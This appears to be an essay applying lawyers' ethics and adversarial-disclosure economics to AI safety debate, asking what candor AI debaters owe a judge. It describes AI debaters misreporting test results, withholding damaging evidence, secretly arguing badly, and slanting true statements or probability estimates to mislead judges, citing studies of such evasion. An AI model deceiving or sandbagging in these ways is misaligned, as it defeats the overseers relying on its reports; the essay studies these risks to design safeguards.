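Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, started the modern philosophical debate about legal ethics in 1975. He worried that the role makes lawyers "at best systematically amoral," technicians who serve almost any legal end. A lawyer might, for example, help a client disinherit her children for being anti-war activists, or help a rich client use a tax loophole the lawyer thinks is unfair. Wasserstrom recognized that ordinary morality also includes one-sided loyalties, since nobody expects parents to care as much about other children as their own. But he put the burden of proof on anyone who says a role permits what would otherwise be wrong.

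Wasserstrom thought that criminal defense could meet this burden. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he reasoned that losing one's liberty is very serious, that the state has vast resources to prosecute, and that one may doubt whether punishment is right even when the accused did wrong. It therefore makes sense to give someone the job of making the best possible case for the accused, regardless of its merits. He doubted that these reasons extended to much of lawyers' other work.

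Wasserstrom also compared lawyers with doctors in a passage that appears in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, a page of course materials. He argued that trying to cure disease is good in itself, unlike trying to win every lawsuit. An advocate also "directly says and affirms things" to persuade others that the client should win, whether or not the advocate thinks so, while a doctor can treat a patient without professing any belief in the patient's projects. An AI debater is much like a lawyer in this respect, because all it does is make assertions to a judge.

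Some writers deny that the lawyer's role departs from ordinary morality. Wu (2025) argues this by drawing on W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and have to weigh them when they conflict. On a view like this, a lawyer's loyalty could count as an ordinary duty to a client who relies on the lawyer's commitment, but it would still have to be weighed against duties to other people.

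Charles Fried's 1976 article "The Lawyer as Friend" offered another way to justify a lawyer's loyalty by ordinary morality. Fried argued that we may favor our friends over strangers as long as we respect the strangers' rights, and that a lawyer is a special-purpose friend who adopts the client's interests as their own. If a client won unjustly within the rules, Fried held the legal system responsible, not the lawyer.

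Critics objected to Fried's comparison of lawyers to friends. Susan Wolf pointed out that adopting a friend's interests makes you responsible for those interests. Simon complained that adopting someone's interests for money fits the definition of prostitution better than that of friendship. Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff objected that the comparison works only because Fried describes a friend who resembles a lawyer. Yet Luban and Wendel think Fried described something real. Luban has watched law students who represent asylum seekers and victims of domestic violence become so absorbed in their clients' lives that their teachers have to warn them about boundaries.

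### Letting clients make their own choices

Stephen Pepper and others based their defense on autonomy. People have a right to pursue their own ends within the law, but the law is hard to understand without help. A lawyer who helps only with ends that the lawyer approves of takes away some of that freedom. Wasserstrom, setting out the defenders' case, wrote that the result would be "an oligarchy of lawyers" if lawyers generally did this.

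Monroe Freedman tied autonomy to the American constitutional rights to due process and counsel. He concluded that a defense lawyer's duties to the client come before the duty of candor to the court, so a lawyer should let a client testify falsely if the client insists. In response, Warren Burger, then an appeals court judge, and two other federal judges filed disciplinary grievances against him. Few lawyers would go as far as Freedman, but his reasoning shows that when zeal is based on a client's rights, those rights can outweigh the court's interest in an accurate verdict.

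Luban and Wendel test the autonomy argument on the lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. The manufacturer's lawyers asked the women humiliating questions about sex and hygiene and demanded the names of their sexual partners. The lawyers said the answers might reveal another cause of the infections, and the judge allowed the questions. According to Luban and Wendel, everyone understood that the real purpose was to intimidate the women, and many of them dropped their cases.

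Luban and Wendel argue that the lawyers can't say they were only defending their client's autonomy, because they did so by humiliating innocent people. The client was also a corporation, which has no human dignity to protect.

This exchange raises the question of whether a role can change what an act is. Arthur Applbaum argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a new description of an act doesn't erase the old one. A batter whose home run goes through a neighbor's window has also broken a window. Surgery is a difficult case for Applbaum, because cutting someone with a knife would be maiming in a street fight, and the surgeon's role seems to make it a different act. But surgeons normally have the patient's consent and act for the patient's benefit, and the women in the Dalkon Shield cases had neither protection. Likewise, a debater that tells the judge a function returned −2 when it returned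 0 has given a false report, whether or not its developers call that advocacy.

### Settling disputes among people who disagree

From about 2000, a group of scholars argued that lawyers should be understood as working in a political institution, rather than compared with friends or parents. Tim Dare and Bradley Wendel start from the fact that people in a free society disagree about morality but still need to settle their disputes peacefully. Law provides a settlement that people can accept even when they dislike the result. A lawyer who refuses on moral grounds to help with lawful ends substitutes a private view for that settlement. Lawyers may refuse, but on this account they should do so rarely.

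In Dare's version, moral reasons justify having the institution, and the institution's rules justify what a lawyer does within it. The rules give the lawyer what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to reopen the moral question in each case. A referee has a similar reason for enforcing the offside rule without asking which team deserves to win.

Daniel Markovits asks lawyers to go further and efface their own beliefs about the cases they argue. He calls this virtue "negative capability," the poet John Keats's phrase for being at ease with uncertainty. Luban objects that lawyers who pushed their own judgment aside contributed to several major scandals, including the collapse of Enron. In partial defense of Markovits, Luban and Wendel suggest that negative capability may be a virtue in a trial lawyer but a vice in one who gives confidential advice.

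Under American rules, an advocate may press any position that isn't frivolous, but an adviser must give candid and independent advice. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US government lawyers wrote secret opinions approving the CIA's torture of detainees. Luban and Wendel think these lawyers confused the two jobs by giving the government the answer it wanted when their task was to say what the law required. Wendel considers this a betrayal of their role because, in his theory, lawyers owe fidelity to the law and not to whatever the client wants.

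Luban still doubts that any role can switch off a person's moral judgment, since the lawyer remains a moral agent and can see the damage done to others. Wendel replies that nobody can work in a constant state of moral alarm, just as an emergency physician can't feel anguish for every patient. But he treats the rules of the role as presumptive duties that a strong enough reason can override. Although Wendel is one of the main defenders of the lawyer's role, he gives up the strict form of non-accountability in *Lawyer Shaming* (2022), which discusses a campaign to shame law firms that worked for Donald Trump's election campaign. He concludes that lawyers are accountable for the clients they take, that many of them have a complete defense, and that the value of legality is a weighty but not conclusive justification.

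### Which reasons apply to an AI debater?

These writers were all discussing human lawyers, so applying their reasons to AI debaters is an extrapolation. The table gives the results for an ordinary debate about a factual or technical question, such as whether a function has a bug.

| Reason for partisan advocacy | What it protects | Does it apply to an AI debater? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the truth | An accurate verdict | Yes, as far as partisanship makes the verdict more accurate |
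| Protecting rights | A person facing the power of the state | No, unless the debate decides a person's case |
| Autonomy and dignity | A client's freedom to pursue lawful ends | No, because nobody has chosen the answer as an end |
| Legitimacy | Peaceful settlement among people who disagree | Only weakly |

None of Wasserstrom's reasons for zealous criminal defense applies to the code debate. Nobody goes to prison if the "no bug" side loses, the two debaters usually have similar resources, and a bug report isn't a punishment. The autonomy argument also fails, because "no bug" isn't any person's position. The closest thing to a client is the developer running the debate, who wants the right verdict. If the debate were about whether to grant someone asylum, and one debater spoke for the applicant, the applicant would be a client, and Wasserstrom's reasons and the autonomy argument would both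 apply.

Legitimacy is harder to apply to AI debate. A court's judgment can bind the parties even if it is mistaken, because a society needs some way to end disputes, but a mistaken verdict on the function resolves nothing because the function still fails. On politically divisive questions, people may reasonably want to hear their side argued well, whether or not this makes the verdict more accurate. The worry about an oligarchy of lawyers also applies to AI debaters. A debater that secretly argues badly because it has decided which side should win takes the decision away from the judge, while one that openly concedes and explains why leaves the judge free to disagree.

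That leaves finding the truth as the main reason for zeal, and it can still justify a lot. A strong case for the wrong answer may force the other debater to explain why the right answer is right, and a debater that gives up too easily may abandon a correct answer. But if accuracy is the only goal, a debater has no other goal that could justify sacrificing it.

One of Freedman's hardest questions about criminal defense was whether a lawyer should try to discredit a witness who the lawyer knows is telling the truth. Someone who answers yes can argue that protecting the rights of the accused justifies the damage to the court's understanding. An AI debater has no comparable excuse for knowingly casting doubt on an accurate test result. Missing a bug may well be worse than raising a false alarm, for example in medical device software. The developer can allow for that, without wanting either debater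 to mislead anyone, by telling the judge to require stronger evidence before accepting "no bug."

Luban and Wendel mention an influential view on which people may break the rules of a role if that best serves the role's purpose. On this view, a debater whose purpose is to help the judge could concede whenever a concession would help more than further argument. But the debater would have to judge when that is the case, and the debate is supposed to check that judgment. A developer could respond as Wendel does for lawyers, with a presumption in favor of the role that only strong reasons can override. An accurate test result that leaves a debater with no further argument is much more likely to qualify than a vague sense that the other side is probably right.

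Fried's claim that the institution is to blame fits AI debaters better than it fits lawyers. A lawyer chose the profession and can usually turn a client down, but a debater assigned a position has no say in the matter. Responsibility for a persuasive false argument therefore falls largely on the people who set up the debate. They also bear Wasserstrom's burden of proof, and have to show that assigning a debater the wrong answer helps the judge more than it misleads.

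The difference between advocates and advisers also matters for AI debate, because under Irving and colleagues' proposal, a model trained as an advocate would later work as an adviser, with no opponent and often for people who can't check what it tells them. Even the strongest defenses of partisan argument in court don't apply to that job.

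## What does the duty of candor to the court forbid and require?

Lawyers may argue for a position they don't believe, but they may not lie to the court to win. In American law, the main limits are in the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements and requires them to disclose a few things that hurt their own side. They may stay silent about much else. AI debaters need a similar line between arguing for an answer and deceiving the judge, though perhaps not in the same place.

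### False statements and false evidence

Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* reproduces the ABA's rule and official comments almost word for word. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court. Before 2002 the ABA applied this prohibition only to material statements, meaning those that could affect the outcome, but it now covers trivial ones too. A lawyer who realizes that an earlier statement was false must correct it if it was material.

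Lawyers also must not offer evidence they know is false, even if the client insists. If only part of a witness's testimony would be false, the lawyer may call the witness but must not elicit that part. A lawyer who learns after offering evidence that it was false should first ask the client in private to help correct it. If the client refuses, the lawyer may have to withdraw from the case. If withdrawing isn't possible or wouldn't undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court, even if this reveals something the client said in confidence.

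Most of these duties depend on what the lawyer actually knows. A lawyer who reasonably believes that evidence is false, but doesn't know it, may offer it or refuse to. However, the lawyer must let a criminal defendant testify unless the lawyer knows the testimony will be false. Under the comments, lawyers should resolve doubts in the client's favor but not ignore an obvious falsehood.

The standard is stricter for what lawyers assert on their own authority. Court filings usually present the client's account, so the lawyer doesn't need personal knowledge of it. But a lawyer who tells the judge something from their own knowledge must know that it's true, or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. This stricter standard fits an AI debater better, because the debater usually has no client or witness supplying its claims. It should check the function from the code example before saying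 that the function handles negative numbers, and not say so just because it hasn't noticed a problem.

The lack of a client doesn't weaken the duty. *Candor in Context*, a commentary on the rules, describes the general understanding that lawyers who represent themselves owe the court the same candor as those who represent others, because the court relies on their statements just as much. The commentary also acknowledges a competing view.

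### What a lawyer may leave out

Lawyers have to volunteer much more about the law than about the facts. If a state's highest court has rejected a client's legal theory and the opposing lawyer has missed the case, the client's lawyer must tell the judge about it, because Rule 3.3 requires disclosure of directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction. If the same lawyer knows of a witness whose testimony would hurt the client, they usually need not disclose it unless the other side properly requests that information. The rule's comments describe legal argument as a discussion that seeks the correct legal premises, but describe each side as responsible for presenting its own half of the facts.

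Suppose the debater assigned "no bug" has privately run the function on −5 and −2 and seen it return 0. Under the lawyers' rules, it could keep this to itself and argue from tests on positive numbers, but it couldn't tell the judge that the function works on every list. It would probably also break the rules by saying, "I tested the function, and it returned 8 for 3, 8 and 5," because the judge would take this as a fair report of the testing. According to the comments, failing to disclose something can sometimes amount to an affirmative misrepresentation.

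Letting a debater stay silent makes some sense when the opponent can run the same test, but less when only one debater has access to the evidence, or when finding the flaw would take far more work than hiding it, as with obfuscated arguments.

### Weak arguments and personal assurances

Other rules limit what an advocate may argue. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a training packet for corporate lawyers, reprints the ABA's full set of rules. Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer needs a non-frivolous basis in law and fact for every claim and defense. An argument is frivolous if the lawyer can't support it with a good-faith argument under existing law or for changing the law, but not just because the lawyer expects it to lose.

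This gives advocates a reason to stop that doesn't depend on how confident they are. The "no bug" debater may be 90% sure it's on the wrong side and still have a reasonable argument. After the test returns 0, it could argue that the function only ever receives prices, if the program's documentation supports that. If it can only suggest, without evidence, that the test must have malfunctioned, it has run out of good-faith arguments and should stop.

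Rule 3.1 makes an exception for criminal defense, where a lawyer with no good argument for innocence may still make the prosecution prove every element of the crime. A debater could similarly point out that its opponent hasn't produced a failing input. This is honest because it doesn't claim that no such input exists, but the debater can no longer say it once the opponent produces one.

Rule 3.4(e) forbids lawyers to state a personal opinion at trial about whether a cause is just, a witness is credible or a defendant is guilty. They also may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts unless they are testifying. A related rule generally keeps a lawyer from acting as both advocate and necessary witness in the same trial because, according to its comments, people may not be able to tell whether a statement from a lawyer who does both is proof or commentary on the proof.

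AI debaters can easily blur this line. "I have examined the function carefully and am certain it is correct" sounds like testimony, but the judge can't question the debater about how it examined the function. In an assigned-position debate, both sides can make this claim, so it gives the judge no evidence about who is right, though it may still be persuasive. In open debate, one debater chose its answer, so its confidence might be informative. Even then, the judge would do better to get this information through the protocol, for example by asking the model for its answer before the debate, than from a debater who is trying to win.

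The rules also allow lawyers to stand firm against a judge who abuses them, but lawyers should not respond in kind. The comments on the rules recommend "patient firmness" over belligerence or theatrics, partly because it preserves a record that a higher court can review. A debater facing a skeptical judge can likewise restate its best evidence, so that anyone who later audits the debate can see whether the judge ignored it.

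### When nobody speaks for the other side

Courts sometimes hear one party alone, for example when someone urgently needs a restraining order. In these ex parte hearings, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the judge every known material fact the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt the lawyer's own case. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge then depends entirely on the lawyer who appears. In ordinary trials, according to the comments to the rule, lawyers normally present one side because they expect an opponent to present the other.

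A lone AI consultant is in the same position as that lawyer. Under a version of Rule 3.3(d), a consultant assigned "no bug" could still argue for its answer, but it would have to report that the function returned 0 for −5 and −2. This would make consultancy much safer for someone who wants to use the consultant's advice, but much less useful as the worst-case baseline that Michael and colleagues wanted.

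The reasoning behind the rule may extend to some debates that have two sides, because an opponent who is much weaker or can't see the evidence fails to present the other side's case, just as an absent one does. The ABA's rule itself applies only when the other side is absent.

### The prosecutor's extra duty

Prosecutors must disclose more than other advocates, even when the other side is present and well represented. Rule 3.8(d) requires them to give the defense, in good time, all evidence or information they know of that tends to show innocence or make the offense less serious.

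The constitutional version of this duty comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion, Boblit, did the killing. His lawyer conceded first-degree murder and asked the jury only to spare Brady's life. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back the one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and the jury sentenced Brady to death.

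The Court's opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, held that the prosecution violates due process if it suppresses favorable evidence that the defense has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if it acts in good faith. Brady got a new trial on his punishment but not on his guilt, because the Maryland court had concluded that the suppressed statement could not have reduced the crime below first-degree murder. His lawyer's concession had not hurt him on the question of guilt, but without the statement the lawyer couldn't make the best argument for mercy.

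A footnote in the opinion quotes Simon Sobeloff, who represented the federal government before the Supreme Court as Solicitor General. He described himself as an advocate, but for a client whose chief business was "not to achieve victory but to establish justice." An AI debater is in a similar position, because the developer wants the right verdict and doesn't get it if the debater wins by hiding the test result.

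The comparison with prosecutors is limited because they can drop a weak case, and Rule 3.8(a) forbids them to pursue a charge they know lacks probable cause, whereas an assigned debater has to argue whatever position it is given. Prosecutors also have extra duties because the state has greater power and convicting an innocent person is so serious. Those reasons don't apply to debaters, so a duty to share evidence would have to be justified by accuracy alone.

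### The client who plans to lie

Candor is hardest to reconcile with loyalty when the client wants to lie. Freedman made his case for putting the client first in a 1966 article on what he called the three hardest questions for criminal defense lawyers. He concluded that a lawyer may discredit a truthful witness, put a witness on the stand knowing that the witness will commit perjury, and give legal advice that will probably tempt the client to lie.

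Freedman thought that lawyers can't find out everything the client knows, keep it confidential, and be candid with the court all at once, though they are supposed to do all three. A client who learns that the lawyer will report a planned lie will stop telling the lawyer the truth. Lawyers could protect themselves by taking care not to find out too much, but Freedman thought this would leave the client without proper help, so he gave up candor instead.

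Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a real example in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986). Emanuel Whiteside had stabbed Calvin Love during an argument over marijuana in Love's apartment. Whiteside told his appointed lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced that Love had one. Nobody else there had seen a gun, and the police didn't find one. Robinson explained that self-defense didn't require an actual gun, only a reasonable belief that Love had one nearby.

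About a week before trial, Whiteside said for the first time that he had seen "something metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked about it, Whiteside answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead." Robinson told him that saying this in court would be perjury, and that Robinson would have to inform the court and would seek to withdraw from the case. Whiteside then testified that he "knew" Love had a gun but admitted on cross-examination that he hadn't seen one. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder.

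Whiteside argued that Robinson's threats had deprived him of a proper defense. A federal appeals court agreed, partly because Robinson had threatened to break a client's confidence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Warren Burger, Freedman's old critic and by then Chief Justice, wrote for five justices that the right to counsel does not include a right to a lawyer who will cooperate with planned perjury. The other four agreed only with the result. The decision established that the Constitution permits what Robinson did, but it did not require every lawyer to do the same.

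Robinson refused to help with the lie but argued the case just as firmly. To support the claim that Whiteside had reason to be afraid, he presented evidence that people had seen Love with a sawed-off shotgun on other occasions, that the police search may have been careless, and that Love's family had emptied the apartment soon afterward. Robinson also explained self-defense to Whiteside. Freedman's critics worried about this kind of legal advice because a dishonest client could use it to invent a better story, but here it gave the client a truthful defense he hadn't known he had. A developer could similarly tell a debater which honest arguments are open to its side, instead of leaving it to assume that it has to deny the test result.

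Robinson could be unusually sure the testimony would be false, because Whiteside had told him why he wanted to give it. Justice John Paul Stevens warned that lawyers should be slow to feel certain that testimony is false, since an honest witness may remember a detail late. Similarly, a note in a model's private reasoning that reads "the function is broken, but I have to say it works" is strong evidence that the model knows its claim is false, while a note expressing doubt is not.

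American jurisdictions have disagreed about how far candor should override confidentiality. From 1984 to 2006, North Dakota Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* required lawyers to disclose false evidence they had offered unless it was in the client's own testimony. In Washington, D.C., lawyers must correct their own false statements unless doing so would reveal protected confidences, according to the D.C. Bar's comments. These exceptions protect clients who confide in their lawyers. An AI debater that runs a test by itself doesn't need them because it has nobody's confidence to protect.

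English barristers' duty to the court overrides their duty to the client. In *Rondel v Worsley* (1967), Lord Reid said that a barrister must raise every issue and argument that might help the client but, as an officer of the court, must not mislead it, whatever the client wants. Under the Bar's current handbook, a barrister whose client has privately confessed may still test the prosecution's evidence, but may not put forward a positive case that the confession contradicts, such as that somebody else did it. If the client refuses to allow a disclosure needed to avoid misleading the court, the barrister must stop acting but must not tell the court why.

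That distinction between testing a case and asserting a false one is useful for debaters. After privately discovering the bug, the "no bug" debater could still ask whether its opponent's test used the right version of the code, but it couldn't claim that the test used the wrong one. Under the English rules, a lawyer withdraws from the case when this distinction can't resolve a conflict, but a debater with an assigned position usually has no equivalent option.

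### Should advocates have to tell the whole truth?

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge, thought the existing rules required far too little of lawyers. In "The Search for Truth" (1975), he argued that the adversary system ranks truth too low among the values a court should serve. Advocates want to win, and many of their standard techniques work just as well for hiding the truth as for finding it. Frankel didn't think judges could fix this by asking more questions. Unlike the lawyers, a judge has not investigated the case and may intervene based on a partial or distorted picture of it.

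He proposed new duties for lawyers, subject to privileges such as the one against self-incrimination. They would have to report relevant evidence and witnesses that they didn't plan to use. They would have to prevent or report false statements by their clients and witnesses, along with omissions that made other statements misleading. When they questioned witnesses, they would have to aim for the whole truth.

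Freedman replied in the same volume of the law review that a trial is more than a search for truth, because a society that respects individual dignity will sometimes put other values first. The privilege against self-incrimination, for example, is meant to spare even a well-informed witness from having to testify. He counted a lawyer's zeal and silence among such protections.

This answer has little force in a debate about a function, which involves no such rights. Frankel's proposals therefore seem better suited to AI debaters than to lawyers.

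However, a debater that must hand over every damaging fact it finds has a reason not to look for any. If the "no bug" debater never runs the function on negative numbers, it has nothing to disclose. Lawyers can avoid inconvenient knowledge in the same way. Unlike courts, developers can record every test a debater runs and every passage it opens, and give the record to the opponent without relying on the debater's honesty. They could also make both debaters run an agreed set of tests before they start arguing.

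Debate is also supposed to work when a debater wants to deceive the judge, but a duty of full disclosure helps most with debaters that already follow rules. For debaters that don't, an opponent with access to the same evidence is a better safeguard.

### Rules for AI debaters

The table adapts these duties for debates about factual and technical questions.

| Lawyer's duty | Rule for an AI debater | Where the analogy fails |
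|---|---|---|
| Make no false statements, and correct earlier ones (3.3) | Never misreport the evidence, and correct errors as soon as they come to light | Courts can question a lawyer about what they knew, but a model's account of its own knowledge may be unreliable |
| Disclose adverse controlling law (3.3) | Point out a governing specification or definition that counts against its side | Many questions have no controlling authority |
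| Offer no evidence known to be false (3.3) | Never invent quotations, test results or sources | Lawyers often get evidence from clients, while a debater that invents a result has deceived the judge by itself |
| Disclose all material facts when the other side is absent (3.3(d)) | As a lone consultant, report the important facts on both sides | Experimenters may want an uncandid consultant as a worst case |
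| Make no frivolous arguments (3.1) | Stop defending a point when no good-faith argument for it remains | Lawyers can settle or withdraw, but a no-concession prompt leaves a debater no way out |
| Give no personal opinions (3.4(e)) | Don't vouch for its own sincerity or cite private checks that the judge can't inspect | A debater's real belief may be useful evidence if the protocol collects it separately |
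| Give favorable evidence to the defense (3.8(d), *Brady*) | Share evidence that helps the opponent | Debaters usually have equal resources, and neither is accusing a person |
| Put the court before the client (English barristers) | Put the judge's accurate understanding of the evidence before winning | The debater has no client, so the conflict is with its reward |

None of these rules requires a debater to abandon its overall answer because it privately thinks the other side is right. The rule on frivolous arguments comes closest, but it applies only when the debater has no reasonable argument left. A prompt that forbids concession is compatible with most of the rules in the table if it lets debaters admit particular facts. It conflicts with them when the admitted facts settle the whole question, for example when the function has to handle negative numbers and the judge has just watched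 it fail to do so.

Lawyers who break these rules risk losing their license, and most expect to appear before the same judges again. A model has no career to protect, so whether it follows a candor rule depends on its training and on the reward at stake. Writing the rule into a prompt may therefore affect a model's behavior much less than adopting the rule affects lawyers' behavior.

### Is a ban on falsehood enough?

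A debater can give the judge a distorted picture using only true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine a case of this where the verdict is also correct. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. If the debater arguing that it's unsafe keeps choosing, from many true pieces of evidence, those that point to neglected maintenance, the judge may form a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked the debaters to settle. The opponent gains little by contesting this, since blame doesn't affect the verdict.

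Holland and colleagues studied this mathematically, using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, in which the opponent may object to a debater's probability estimates. A judge can check an estimate only approximately, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. This lets a debater shade many estimates slightly in one direction. They proved that small enough shading barely changes the debater's chance of winning, while the information it conveys about some other matter builds up over the rounds.

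Their partial remedy lets the opponent also challenge the average error over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out but a consistent lean does not, so checking 100 rounds together can reveal a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single check can detect. When the claim under debate is true, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this rule, and a debater with a large enough lean wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more checking, and the guarantee covers only a consistent lean. The results also concern how much information a transcript carries, so they don't show that a human judge would notice that information or believe something false because of it.

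Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, and they had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in styles meant to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

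The slanted style moved verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). It did this whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the study can't show which of them matter.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, which favored strong examples. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the slanted version, although exposing slant is a large part of an opponent's job. A live opponent might have reduced the effect or used the same styles itself.

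Only 30% of readers correctly identified the slanted side. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that noticing the slant helps people resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among readers who gave explanations, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is also only a correlation, but it is a good reason to test instructions that direct judges to the evidence.

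A candor rule can deal with some slanting. Frankel's proposed duty to report omissions that make other statements misleading would cover a debater who quotes "the bridge passed inspection" and leaves out "except for two cracked supports." The opponent can point to the missing words, and the judge can see that they matter. A rule against slanted emphasis or style is much harder to write, because every advocate has to put something first and no particular sentence is false. A strict rule would also let debaters attack any effective argument as slanted.

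## Do fact-finders decide better after hearing committed opponents?

Fact-finders can decide better after hearing committed opponents, under certain conditions. Committed opponents help most when each side can find the evidence that favors it, neither side can fake evidence, and the judge considers what each side may be leaving out. Economists have used mathematical models to explain why these conditions matter, and psychologists have tested some of these ideas on people. Experiments also show that people who argue for a side tend to start believing in it, even when they were assigned that side at random.

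### When competition brings out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models judges who depend on biased sources that can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose a consultant wants the judge to believe that the function from the code example works. The function passed seven of the consultant's ten tests, and the consultant reports only the seven passes. A judge who knows the number of tests and what the consultant wants should conclude that the function failed the other three. The consultant gains nothing by hiding the failures, so this judge can get the truth from a single biased source.

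A judge who doesn't know how many tests there were may take the seven passes at face value. An opponent with the same test records can correct this by reporting the three failures. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed judge, but it helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for all the information to come out is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

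A debate between opposing answers seems to meet this condition, since one debater always has an incentive to show the judge which answer is right. But that debater also needs evidence the judge can check. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can tell there is a flaw but can't show it to anyone.

Real judges probably need an opponent more than an ideal judge would. Montero and Sheth explain in *Naivety about hidden information* that a lone party will disclose everything only if its audience treats every omission with extreme suspicion. Earlier experiments found that people aren't suspicious enough.

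The answer depends on what is assumed about evidence. According to Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, parties who can falsify evidence at some cost exaggerate less when both testify than when only one does. But if disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding a party can then leave the judge worse off. A tight word limit might have this effect in an AI debate, because each fact a debater discloses leaves less room for anything else.

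Letting the parties attack each other doesn't always help either. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modeled a party who questions the opponent to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something. Without suitable safeguards, this questioning made the court's decisions worse.

### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

Someone has to find evidence before anyone can disclose it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to motivate investigators to search for evidence when searching takes effort and their pay can depend only on the final decision.

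To illustrate their reasoning with numbers, suppose a town is deciding whether to raise a road's speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. A search of the traffic records has a 40% chance of finding a good reason to raise the limit. A search of the hospital records has an independent 40% chance of finding an equally good reason to lower it. If the searches find only one reason, the town acts on it. If they find neither or both, it leaves the limit alone. Each search takes one unit of effort.

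The town could hire one neutral investigator and pay a bonus whenever the limit changes. A bonus for leaving it alone would reward the investigator for doing nothing. An investigator who does one search has a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because the second search may find a reason that cancels the one found by the first. The bonus has to be at least 12.5 units for the extra eight percentage points to be worth the one unit of effort the second search takes. The town then expects to pay 6 units for two units of effort.

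Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the limit moves their way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of finding a reason while the opponent finds none, and an advocate who doesn't search never earns the bonus. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the town expects to pay 2 units in total, which just covers the advocates' effort.

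If each search has a 60% chance of success, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to do both, because the second search lowers the chance of being paid from 60% to 48%. The advocates will still work for 4.2. The neutral investigator is also tempted to hide evidence, because after finding both reasons, they can collect the bonus by reporting only one.

The most important assumption is that the town can pay only for decisions. If it can verify the evidence itself, it can offer 2.5 units for each reason found, in either direction. The neutral investigator will then do both searches for an expected payment of 2 units and has no motive to hide anything, so the advocates no longer have an advantage.

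Developers who reward AI debaters based only on the judge's verdict are in the position the town started in. But if a program can check whether an input makes a function fail, they could reward a model for each distinct failure it finds, and might not need an advocate to motivate the search. The case for advocates is also stronger when there are real considerations on both sides, as with the speed limit. A single failing input, by contrast, can show that a function has a bug, however many other tests it passes.

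Where the argument applies, it supports firmness because an advocate who privately expects to lose and gives up before searching leaves half the evidence unexamined.

### What a judge can infer from silence

Judges sometimes have to decide a case when neither side has produced decisive evidence. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone (the inquisitorial procedure). Shin assumed that the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, but the adversarial procedure still did better because the arbitrator could decide which party had to prove its case.

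A simplified example shows why this helps. A supplier and a customer disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. When the supplier is right, it has proof 90% of the time, but when the customer is right, it has proof only 30% of the time. Whoever has proof shows it.

Suppose neither party shows proof. This happens 10% of the time when the supplier is right and 70% of the time when the customer is right, so the odds are seven to one in the customer's favor. An arbitrator who therefore rules against the supplier is wrong only when the supplier is right but has no proof, which is 5% of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the other 40% of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so this arbitrator errs in 20% of all cases.

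The benefit in this example comes entirely from the difference in how often the two parties have proof. If both had proof 60% of the time, the arbitrator could infer nothing from silence, and the error rate would again be 20%. Shin's 1996 version of the paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

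In the code debate, the burden of proof should usually fall on the debater who says there is a bug. If the function is broken, that debater can often prove it with one input, so a long search that finds nothing is evidence that the function works. If the other debater can't prove that the function works on every possible list, that is much weaker evidence of a bug, because such proofs are hard to produce even for correct code.

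Shin's model assumes that the arbitrator reasons carefully about what each party would have shown if it could, but people may not do this. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that decision makers did not reason this way in experimental disputes where the decisive fact never came out. In the version published in 2004, decision makers were more accurate in these cases under the inquisitorial procedure.

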